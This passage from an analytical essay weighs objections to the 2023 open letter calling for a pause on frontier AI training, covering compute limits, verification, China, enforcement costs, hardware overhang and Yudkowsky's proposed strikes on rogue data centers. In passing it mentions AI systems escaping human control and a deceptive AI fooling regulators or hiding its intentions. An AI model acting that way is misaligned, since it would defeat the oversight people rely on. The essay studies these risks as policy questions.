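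OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, which made it hard to use as a limit. If Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP were off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the true total would lie between about 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25, and a rival planning a run of 3 × 10^25 could not tell whether it was within the limit. A regulator can avoid this problem fairly easily by forbidding runs above a round number, which doesn't require knowing how much compute GPT-4 used.

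Another of Altman's remarks at MIT is harder to answer. He said OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* gives the example of a plug-in, released in late March, that let the model browse the internet. Web access lets a model do more, and do more harm, without a larger training run. Computation is a reasonable proxy for what a model gains in training, but a limit on it misses what engineers add afterwards.

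So no measure existed in March 2023. Of the five gaps, this was the easiest to close with something workable, but it is less clear whether a workable measure would have limited the right danger.

#### Inspection

Nobody outside the labs was checking what they trained. By 2025 the letter's idea of tracking computing power had reached the United Nations, whose *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verifying what developers do. The two broad approaches it describes are controlling where the hardware goes and changing its design.

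In the same month, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would restrict access to computing resources so that nobody could train dangerously powerful models. They also observed that the infrastructure remained largely unregulated. More than two years after the letter, the critics were still right that no such system was in place. The claim that nobody could build one looked weaker, since people were working out designs. However, a design alone does not show that the system would catch cheating.

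#### Penalty

A lab that ignored the pause would have broken no law, so it could not have been fined. Any embarrassment would probably have been slight, because all its rivals were ignoring the pause too.

Besides national agencies with enforcement powers, the institute proposed in April that developers of general-purpose AI be strictly liable for harm, meaning they would pay whether or not they had been careless. Liability is poorly suited to enforcing a pause, because a lab that secretly trained a forbidden model and hurt nobody would owe nothing. It is also a weak deterrent against the worst outcome described in the letter, a loss of control over civilisation, because there may be no court left to sue in. An agency that can stop a training run beforehand answers the objection much better, but no country had one in March 2023.

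Yudkowsky's institute later tried to design a way for states to enforce a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe applications. The missing institution can therefore at least be described in some detail, but governments would still have to want it, which brings back the charge that a pause is infeasible.

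#### The cost of stopping first

City A.M.'s *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’* reports that Hoffman pressed this point at CogX, asking whether the people who agreed to pause would be the ones who care about humanity. If they are, a voluntary pause holds back the careful developers while the others continue. In the payoff tables, a lab in this position, pausing while its rival races, gets the lowest score in both games.

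The institute had anticipated this objection, arguing that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'" and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. The first argument was about other countries. It also applies to a developer with a long lead, but not to one whose nearest competitor is a few weeks behind.

The institute could have drawn a better reply from its own figures. If GPT-4 took about 700 percent more computation than the next-largest model, which was Google's, then Google could have kept training larger models during the pause, using up to about eight times as much computation as before, without exceeding a limit set at GPT-4's level. OpenAI had the most to lose, but Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not start "for some time". If that was right, OpenAI could have promised to hold off for at least part of the six months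 with little change to its plans, but it made no such promise.

A lab could still have lost ground by pausing. Outsiders could not see what the labs were preparing, and a lab spends months buying chips and hiring people before a large run begins. Six months was also only the minimum, so a company that joined could not know when it would be free to leave. But for some labs in the spring of 2023, the loss would probably have been smaller than the critics implied, and it would have grown as rivals came closer to matching GPT-4.

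The advocates never really denied that stopping alone was hard. In September Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not halted their work because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". *Keep the Future Human*, a later essay that argues for closing off the path to human-level AI, says that enormous training runs are in a sense easy not to do, because they are so difficult and expensive, but that it is very hard for any one party to hold back alone. Musk, perhaps the letter's most famous signatory, said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", according to Fortune (2023).

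Given that much common ground, the objection defeats a pause that depends on each company's restraint, but it is weaker against one that governments impose, and can even support it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The reason Axios gave was that no single lab could risk slowing down alone, which is roughly what Pichai had told *Hard Fork*.

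## The objection that China would carry on

A government that orders a pause solves Pichai's problem only for the companies under its authority. In the spring of 2023 the US government might have made OpenAI and Google stop on the same day, but it had no such power over Baidu, the Chinese search company that launched a chatbot called Ernie Bot that March. Many critics considered this reason enough to reject the letter. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) still described a "long held belief" that a pause would give China an advantage.

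Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011, told the Australian Financial Review in early April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China", according to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He also thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, and he wanted the companies to meet at once and agree on guardrails because he expected any government response to be clumsy. Schmidt chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and other new technologies, according to PYMNTS (2023).

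Daniel Petre, a technology investor, had told the same newspaper a week or so earlier to imagine that OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had magically stopped. "Do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" he asked, in remarks that Meyer quotes, and he doubted that the Russians would either. The Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank in Washington, wanted America to speed up. Its director, Castro, wrote *The Sky Is Not Falling*, a statement subtitled "Accelerate, Don't Pause", and Axios quoted his warning against "allowing China to gain an advantage".

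By May people were making the same argument against much milder measures. Sam Altman warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang said that the United States had to move fastest. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) quoted both men to rebut them in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay in Foreign Affairs.

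### Hinton's reasons for not signing

Geoffrey Hinton was a more awkward critic for the letter's supporters because he shared their fears. He did much of the pioneering work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI, and left Google at the start of May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger of machines taking control from people. He told CNN that week that he had not signed because "if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't," and added, "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it." Both remarks appear in BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* (2023). CNN's own written report, Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, included the remark about China but not the one about verification.

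He gave a different reason a few days later. In the transcript of PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he calls the six-month pause "completely unrealistic" and doesn't mention China in that answer. He said AI would be so useful for reading medical scans, designing solar cells and forecasting floods that "there is no way that's going to be stopped". He allowed that the letter might have been a sensible way to get media attention. He roughly estimated that 99 percent of spending went on developing AI and 1 percent on its dangers, and he thought the split should be nearer to half and half.

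Hinton combined the two reasons in an NPR interview carried by Connecticut Public (2023). He said the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in America, "because there's so many benefits". This makes China look like the most obvious place for the work to continue, rather than a special case. He applied the same reasoning to American companies. MIT Sloan reported that he told an audience nobody in a capitalist system can stop Google from competing with Microsoft.

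Yet Hinton thought that the American and Chinese governments could make a deal. He told CNN that AI taking over would be like a nuclear war, which everybody loses, and that the two governments "should be able to get agreement" on preventing it. In a PBS NewsHour interview published by Bennett and Cuevas, he called a takeover a threat to the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike. So his remark about China counts against a pause by Americans alone. The letter was addressed to all labs, including Chinese ones on paper, but it contained no plan for bringing them in. An agreement between the two governments would also need somebody to verify it, which Hinton had just said was very hard.

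### Four premises

The objection is usually a single sentence, but anyone who wants to conclude from it that America should not pause has to accept four things:

1. Chinese developers could soon train models more powerful than GPT-4.
2. They would carry on while others paused.
3. Nobody could detect this in time, or prevent it.
4. China's gain would do more harm than the pause averted.

The conclusion needs all of them. If Chinese developers were years away from GPT-4, a short pause would be over before they drew level. If they stopped as well, they would gain nothing. If other countries could spot a forbidden Chinese run early, they could go back to work themselves, and if they could withhold the chips there would be no run to spot. And if China's gain was a smaller evil than the danger averted, it was a price worth paying. (When a country refuses openly, there is no secret to detect, and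 the third premise rests on prevention alone.)

None of the critics argued for all four premises. Petre and Hinton asserted the second, and Charles Mallows gave the beginnings of an argument for it. Mallows wrote in a City A.M. opinion piece, *A six month pause on new artificial intelligence won't stop the race*, that North America and China expected the largest economic gains from AI, and that without both in step the plan looked "destined to fail". Only Hinton mentioned detection. He also assumed the first premise when he told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, that if everybody in the United States stopped, "China would just get a big lead". Castro supported the fourth premise by ridiculing the danger, and Schmidt assumed all four.

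### How long a lead lasts

The first premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose Chinese developers, at their present pace, would need L months to match the best American model. If American labs stop for P months while the Chinese keep that pace, the American lead shrinks to L − P months, so the Americans are still ahead if P is less than L.

The table shows the remaining lead in months for several starting leads. A negative number means China has moved ahead. The last column uses Yudkowsky's figure of thirty years.

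| Lead at the start | After a 6-month pause | After a 24-month pause | After a 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −3 | −21 | −357 |
| 12 months | 6 | −12 | −348 |
| 24 months | 18 | 0 | −336 |
| 36 months | 30 | 12 | −324 |

Chinese AI researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding that their country's large language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. On that estimate, a six-month pause would have used up between a sixth and a quarter of the lead, which supports the Future of Life Institute's claim that six months was too short for others to catch up. This arithmetic can't forecast thirty years of AI progress, but any lead would run out under an indefinite halt if the follower kept going. The letter is partly open to the same objection because it asked for *at least* six months, and three six-month renewals would have used up a two-year lead.

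Schmidt could answer that he said only that China would benefit, not that it would overtake anyone. In that narrow sense he was right. If Chinese labs were two years behind GPT-4, as estimated, they had even more room under the limit than Google did. A Chinese lab could have signed the letter, carried on with every training run it had planned, and finished the six months closer to OpenAI, so it would have had little reason to cheat.

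Losing part of a lead might matter even if the country stays ahead. A large lead lets a country pause later, when its models are more dangerous and it knows better what to test for. Pausing early uses up some of that lead. The advocates would presumably have replied that a lab that won't stop when it is two years ahead is unlikely to stop when it is one year ahead.

The estimate of L is the weak point. It rests on conversations with Chinese researchers, who may have had reasons to play down their own country's work, though the essay also has other evidence. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system that impressed Western reporters in 2021, had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3, but only by combining several models. Baidu launched Ernie Bot with prerecorded demonstrations, and early users found that it made mistakes in simple arithmetic. None of this shows what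 a Chinese lab could have done with more chips and a government pressing for speed. Toner and colleagues recall that American officials during the Cold War planned around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed. They also concede that Chinese AI might start to improve. A two-year lead in 2023 would be no basis for judging a pause proposed later.

### If the follower slows down

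The objection assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace if American ones stopped. Toner and colleagues thought they would probably slow down too, because Chinese developers relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research from abroad.

Suppose American labs lead by L years and pause for P years, during which Chinese labs move at a fraction s of their old pace. The remaining lead is L − sP, so the Americans stay ahead as long as P is less than L/s. If the Chinese labs move at half speed, a two-year lead survives any pause shorter than four years. For that lead to survive a thirty-year pause, they would have to slow to less than a fifteenth of their old pace, which seems a lot to expect just from having no American labs to follow.

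The slowing would probably come late, too. A follower two years behind still has two years of other people's results to work through, and it runs short of things to copy only as it catches up. (OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 left somewhat less to copy than before.) Relying on others' results therefore does more to keep a follower from overtaking than from catching up. A pause could also speed China up, for instance if investors and engineers left the idle American labs for Chinese ones. Even at one and a half times its old pace, though, China would need sixteen months to close a two-year lead, well over the length of a six-month pause.

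### Whether China would have carried on

Petre thought the answer was too obvious to argue about. Schmidt had said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation", a remark Toner and colleagues also quote. By 2023 it was plainly out of date. Chinese rules that took effect that January made companies responsible for dispelling rumours that people spread with their products. A government draft published in April would also have required a model's output and training data to be true and accurate. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank that studies Chinese regulation, called this requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots.

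Censorship also held companies back. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's language models were not allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Developers have only crude ways of controlling what a model writes, so a company that fears punishment has to make its product duller and less useful.

This evidence refutes the claim that an unregulated China was racing a heavily regulated America, but it is much weaker support for the idea that Beijing would have joined a pause. The Chinese government was restricting what chatbots could tell the public for political reasons, and a government can do that while wanting the most powerful models it can get for its army or factories. *Regulate or Compete?*, a forum essay on the China argument in American AI policy, finds that China does not pursue AI leadership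 at all costs. If so, Beijing might slow down in return for something, which is a reason to negotiate, but nobody had opened negotiations in the spring of 2023.

The critics' second premise conflates two claims. The first is that China would carry on if America stopped alone, which is probably true and few of the letter's supporters disputed. The second is that China would carry on whatever America offered. Hinton accepted the first claim and rejected the second, at least where an AI takeover was concerned, although he told Lazarus in an interview for The Spectator that he saw no "chance whatsoever of getting a pause". Max Tegmark's plan, in which each government restrains its own companies before negotiating with the others, is compatible with the first claim but depends on the second being false.

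### Chips as a means of prevention

Hinton devoted one sentence to verification and did not say why it was so hard. But a country that can withhold the chips doesn't need verification, and Chinese developers still relied on American chips. Toner and colleagues identified 17 Chinese language models developed with chips from Nvidia, a Californian company, and only three developed with Chinese-made chips. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seems to have been trained with considerably less computation than good practice called for.

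Chinese companies still had access to American chips in 2023. They already owned some and could rent others through the cloud. Washington could have closed the cloud loophole unusually easily, because providers such as Amazon and Microsoft were American companies that it could give orders to. It would have been harder to stop a Chinese data center full of imported chips. For that, the institute could offer only a future agreement between governments, while Yudkowsky proposed using force.

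Cutting off chips also has a drawback for anyone who hopes for a joint pause. Beijing could reasonably see it as an attempt to win the race rather than end it, and might spend more on making its own chips.

### Whether China's gain would be worse

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by r and raises the chance of Chinese dominance by d. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the dominance, the objection succeeds only when d is more than ten times r. For a six-month pause and a two-year lead, r and d may both be very small, and it isn't obvious which is bigger.

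Castro avoided the problem by treating r as close to zero. "Skynet is not on the horizon," he said, referring to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Someone who believes that can reject a pause even if China would gain only slightly from it. Schmidt could not argue this way, since he thought the dangers might be greater than people were saying. His objection holds only if China's gain would be very harmful or if six months would make almost no difference to safety, and he argued for neither.

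The gain would be large if whoever first builds human-level AI will dominate everyone else for good, which strategists call a "decisive strategic advantage". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this idea spread in American policy circles, along with the belief that such AI was close and would arrive suddenly. On those assumptions, even a few months could decide the outcome. But the same assumptions also add to the other side of the comparison, because a system that could give one government lasting power over all its rivals would presumably be hard for that government to control.

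The institute replied that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system. The phrase "suicide race", which people attribute to Tegmark, is based on the same idea. If the winner loses control, China gains nothing by finishing first, but this applies only to systems that really are uncontrollable. A model that is merely very good at finding flaws in software, for example, could be worth a great deal to the country that had it. The critics had a point because the letter's limit started just above GPT-4, well short of anything that most people expected to escape human control, and a country could still gain from building systems in that range.

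Yudkowsky thought that a smarter-than-human system built with anything like the methods of 2023 would kill everyone, whichever country built it. He therefore saw no Chinese gain to weigh and rejected the fourth premise. But his proposed halt depended much more than the letter's pause did on the other three premises being false as well. America would have lost part of its lead if China had ignored a six-month pause, whereas he believed everyone would die if any country ignored the halt and succeeded in building such a system.

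## The objection that enforcement would do more harm than it prevented

If one defiant country could kill everyone, a pause would require someone with the power to make every country comply, and several critics found that more alarming than GPT-5. They mostly accepted that governments could stop a training run at home, but objected to what governments would have to do to stop it everywhere, and to the consequences. Better inspection doesn't answer this objection and may strengthen it, because a state that can monitor every computer for forbidden training can also monitor it for other things.

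### Ng's dilemma

On 7 April 2023 Andrew Ng discussed the letter online with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. A week later, in his newsletter *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), Ng repeated that the labs could not make a pause work without governments, and added that government intervention would have "an even worse impact on competition and innovation".

Ng offered little support for the second half beyond his earlier remark that governments don't understand the technology. LeCun offered more of a principle, according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He wanted governments to regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft, and to leave research alone, because research produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. But he also said that OpenAI no longer did research and instead developed products, largely for Microsoft,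 and he called stopping that "a question". By that description, the letter's main target was close to what he would let governments regulate, although a model still in training has not reached the public.

Ng made a similar concession. He thought governments had a strong defence in their power to make companies shut down their servers if an AI system caused harm. He therefore relied on state power to halt AI and objected only to using it before any harm occurred. That is reasonable if the harm shows up early and people can undo it. Ng approved of the Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA because no government can switch off a pathogen that has escaped. He thought a comparable escape by an AI was implausible "for decades or maybe centuries", and both men thought human-level AI was decades away.

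The dilemma therefore depends on a forecast that has held up poorly. By 2026 Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, could point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model able to find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people lose control of it. These numbers are judgments, but anyone who finds them even roughly plausible can't count on being able to shut down the servers afterwards.

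### Learning by trial and error

In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, published in Reason magazine the day after the letter came out, Bailey (2023) made the libertarian case against a pause. Under the letter's terms, powerful systems would be allowed only once developers were confident that the effects would be positive. Bailey read this as demanding nearly perfect foresight, which people do not have. Forecasters had wrongly predicted hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s and the extinction of three-quarters of animal species by 2000. He argued that people learn by trial and error instead, and that a moratorium in America and Europe would delay AI's benefits without doing much for safety. He also expected Western labs to be more careful than those in authoritarian countries.

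Trial and error works when people survive the errors, and Yudkowsky denied that they would. The failed predictions that Bailey listed include optimistic ones, such as Moon colonies and ten million driverless cars. His scepticism therefore also applies to the benefits that a pause would delay, and he had no better grounds for forecasting those than for forecasting harms, though he called the benefits only "possibly quite substantial".

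Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending that year at OpenAI working on AI safety, came closer to signing. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he spoke only for himself. He thought the case for extreme caution was "far from absurd", and he did not rule out that advanced AI might need safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. He might have backed a pause if a generative model had caused one major human tragedy.

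Aaronson disagreed with the signatories' reasoning. He asked them whether the same argument would have stopped the printing press, why the pause should last six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and how people who had just been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive could now call it an existential danger. He thought Yudkowsky's camp could answer all four questions and that its position was consistent, but he couldn't see why a story that begins with training GPT-5 and ends with everyone dead was so much more likely than one in which GPT-5 helps to save the world.

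His third question matters most for enforcement. According to him, Yudkowsky's camp answers that scaling can resume when people understand their AIs well enough to explain mathematically why the AIs won't do anything bad. Nobody knows how long that would take, so any powers a government assumed for the pause would have no end date.

(Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a separate criticism, which Narayanan and Kapoor set out in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023): the letter worried about speculative harms and neglected the ones already happening.)

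### Four kinds of pause

The most detailed debate about the harms of enforcing a pause took place in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, according to the blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). They disagreed about whether a pause would help, partly because the word "pause" covered proposals that need very different amounts of policing.

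| Proposal | What stops, and for how long | Who has to enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Frontier training, for six months or so | The labs themselves | Ends with little changed, and costs careful labs most |
| Surgical pause | Frontier training, just before it becomes dangerous and for no longer than the leader's lead | Possibly one leading lab, alone | Nobody may recognise the moment or know the lead |
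| Regulatory pause | Frontier training, until an agency can vet new models | National regulators, with chip-export limits on countries that refuse | The agency may block harmless progress, or a deceptive AI may fool it |
| Total stop | Frontier training, indefinitely | All the major states, with coercion of the rest | Training eventually becomes possible on ordinary computers |

Alexander reports that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the simple pause. Many participants had signed the letter that asked for it, but they had signed to support something stronger. The fear of a global surveillance state applies mainly to the total stop and to a regulatory pause that never ends. It does not apply to a surgical pause by one company, which needs no police.

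### Work that moves abroad

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against any pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She did not expect a treaty that bound every country, so she considered a pause in only some Western countries and predicted that it would shift the work to less careful people. Some developers in those countries would carry on illegally, using hardware abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign labs, perhaps working remotely from home. Governments outside the pause would promote AI research while they had a chance to get ahead.

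Whether this leaves the world worse off depends on how much work moves and how much more dangerous it becomes. Suppose a fraction d of the halted work moves abroad, where each unit is k times as risky. The pause then reduces the total risk if d × k is less than 1. If a quarter of the work moves and becomes three times as risky, the total risk falls by a quarter. If half moves and becomes three times as risky, the total risk rises by half. Belrose did not estimate either number, and the consequences she lists are predictions unsupported by any measured case.

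Controls on chips would keep d down. The debaters broadly agreed that governments in a pause would ban exports of high-performance chips to countries outside it. Yudkowsky says he told the backers of a national ban on new data centers that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center abroad. The backers later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. An export ban would not affect chips already abroad, so Belrose's illegal developers could still rent those.

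Advocates of a long halt accept much of Belrose's reasoning. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese pact without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They conclude that the halt must be global, whereas Belrose concluded from nearly the same premise that there should be no halt.

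### A jump when the pause ends

Belrose's second mechanism would do harm even if nobody cheated. Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, developers can suddenly train much larger models than before. People in this debate call this stored-up potential a hardware overhang. A sudden jump is more dangerous than steady progress because researchers have less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

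Her figures are for long pauses. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, but only by about 15 percent over the letter's six months. Developers also spend more each year, and Gan cites an estimate that the computation used in training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If companies kept buying chips at that rate, they would have twice as much computing power after a six-month pause, a much smaller increase than the roughly eightfold jump the field had just been through with GPT-4.

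For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for examples of overhang. The closest match was the land speed record. It hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, then rose very fast for two years once somebody put one in a car. Even then it did not quite return to the old trend. AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. A ban discourages investors and students, who may be slow to return. It also reduces demand for inputs such as chips. AI companies buy a large share of the world's GPUs, so chips would probably improve more slowly if those companies stopped training.

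This is decent evidence that a jump isn't the likely result, but it doesn't rule one out. Governments rarely ban a technology and then lift the ban completely, so there are few cases to study. Belrose granted, in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, that the overhang problem is less acute if AI development slows down than if it stops. She also said she would accept regulation triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities.

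Growth in computing power can even help. In Gan's model, compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety. Under one version of this policy, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. The policy also requires someone to check that the lab uses its safety compute for safety, which is harder than checking whether a building exists.

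A long pause gets harder to police for the same reason. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that breaks the pause at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After both sides have complied for 24 months, it needs less than six, so inspectors have less than half as long to notice the violation. Belrose predicted that enforcement would become harder with time, and on this point she seems to have been right.

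She also thought a pause would hold back alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, because researchers could test ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers about this, and they said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. But according to Gan, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years earlier. If so, a six-month pause in 2023 would have done less for safety than one now, which favours the surgical pause over the one the letter proposed.

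### Powers that are hard to give back

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, worried that a successful pause could last too long. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments will delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Temporary bans tend to last. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. According to AI Impacts, this happens because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the end date comes, while the industry that opposed it has less money. Barnett thought an AI pause would be especially hard to end because no test can prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions.

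Maintaining the ban would take more and more force. Any country that broke it could become enormously rich, and Barnett pointed out that governments can't even get rid of tax havens, where the temptation is smaller. Training would also get cheaper. If a worldwide restriction made chips eleven times as expensive, but the price of computation kept halving every two to three years, as it has since 1945, the price would return to its original level within seven to ten years. Governments would then have to control much more ordinary hardware, and also the research that makes training more efficient. Barnett concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. He agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but did not think anyone had shown that one was coming.

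Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship "silly". He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, and that voters who dislike AI would turn against a ban once it interfered with their laptops. He also pointed out that California had in effect banned building houses without becoming a police state. Barnett replied that a ban on AI, unlike one on housing, can't have exceptions, because it fails if someone can train the model in Switzerland. Alexander was more afraid of stagnation than of dictatorship. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but thought that a century without AI would more likely than not end in extinction or steep decline.

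Belrose shared Barnett's fear of tyranny but thought a global pause very unlikely. These views are consistent, but the less likely a pause is, the weaker the risk of tyranny becomes as a reason not to campaign for one. If campaigning has a 2 percent chance of producing a global ban, and the ban has a 10 percent chance of turning into a lasting tyranny, the campaign adds a 0.2 percent risk of tyranny. That may still be too much if the tyranny would be permanent, but it is small compared with the chances of catastrophe that many people in this debate accept.

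The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues gives a better idea of which powers a long halt would need. It would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and forbid those above 10^24, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence, and inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think this risk is smaller than the one the world already faces.

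The limit on chips would inconvenience companies and some universities, but it would not affect laptops and gaming computers. The ban on research is closer to what Barnett feared, because it restricts what people may study and publish. It is also hard to leave out, because research reduces the number of chips needed. Barnett cited an estimate that in computer vision the computation needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. At that rate, one chip could do after three years what 16 did at the start. Without the ban, the authorities would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers.

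### The nuclear precedent

Yudkowsky replies that some people in the 1940s and 1950s likewise thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting nuclear weapons. Instead, governments built a system of treaties and inspections that greatly slowed the spread of the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite hating each other. Hardly anyone has ever had to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be a similarly small addition to the list of things people must not do.

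Gerald Monroe had already cited this history in the 2023 debate as evidence that a pause was impossible, because many countries did build the bomb. David Manheim replied that fewer had built it than would have without treaties, and that no arms treaty had yet led to global tyranny. After the exchange, Manheim thought a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, but not hopeless.

The precedent does show that governments can inspect a dangerous technology for decades without tyranny, as long as it depends on a few large facilities. Frontier training met that condition in 2023 and largely still does. Narayanan and Kapoor object that language models are orders of magnitude cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and that the know-how is widespread. They cite a roughly GPT-3-class model that runs on a 2020 MacBook Air. That model was well behind the frontier, where the letter would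 have set its limit, so it is a weak objection to a short pause. It matters more for a thirty-year halt, because the computation a model needs keeps falling, while the amount of uranium a bomb needs does not fall comparably.

Yudkowsky's proposed halt would also have to work better than the nuclear system he cites. That system slowed proliferation but did not stop it, and he says North Korea has about 50 bombs. The world has lived with that failure, but by his account it could not live with even one superintelligence. He proposed an air strike as the response to a country that inspections and diplomacy failed to stop.

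## The proposal to destroy rogue data centers and the response to it

Yudkowsky wanted the threat of air strikes to make them unnecessary. A coalition of states that had halted large training runs would announce that it would destroy any data center built to break the halt. The threat would cover countries outside the coalition, even those with nuclear weapons. A government that believed the threat would have little reason to spend billions of dollars on a data center it expected the coalition to destroy.

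The more a government hopes to gain from a rogue data center, the more likely it must think a strike is before the threat deters it. Suppose a government would gain G from a finished data center and lose L if it were destroyed. Building is worthwhile as long as the chance of a strike is below G / (G + L). If G is three times L, the threat deters only a government that thinks a strike is more than 75 percent likely. If G is nine times L, the figure rises to 90 percent. A government that shared Yudkowsky's fears would expect no gain and need no threat. The threat is aimed at governments that think the danger is imaginary, and they may find it hard to believe that anyone would risk a nuclear war over it.

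Yudkowsky argued that countries should state their intentions plainly so that others would believe them. In a note he added to the TIME article on 31 March 2023, he imagined that Britain, the United States and China had come to fear large training runs, while Russia was building a large GPU cluster and threatening a nuclear response to any attack. The worst case is that Russia expects the allies to back down and the allies feel bound to strike anyway. He thought both world wars had begun through this kind of vagueness, so the allies should say well beforehand what they believe and what they will do. He added that this would hold even if the cluster were harmless, since each side acts on what it believes.

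### The reception

The article came up at a White House press briefing within a day. On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the president's press secretary, whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. She pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter, after which Doocy said that it "sounds crazy" and asked whether it was.

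Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a process and said that the White House had seen the letter. Yudkowsky had declined to sign it, but Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, attributed it to his institute. Neither Doocy nor Jean-Pierre mentioned air strikes, so the exchange does not indicate what the administration thought of them.

The press was rougher. The headline of VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is blunt but defensible, because Yudkowsky had written that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But VICE also told its readers that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke" countries that carried on with their research, and he had written nothing of the kind. (It also turned his ceiling on computing power into a ceiling on electricity.)

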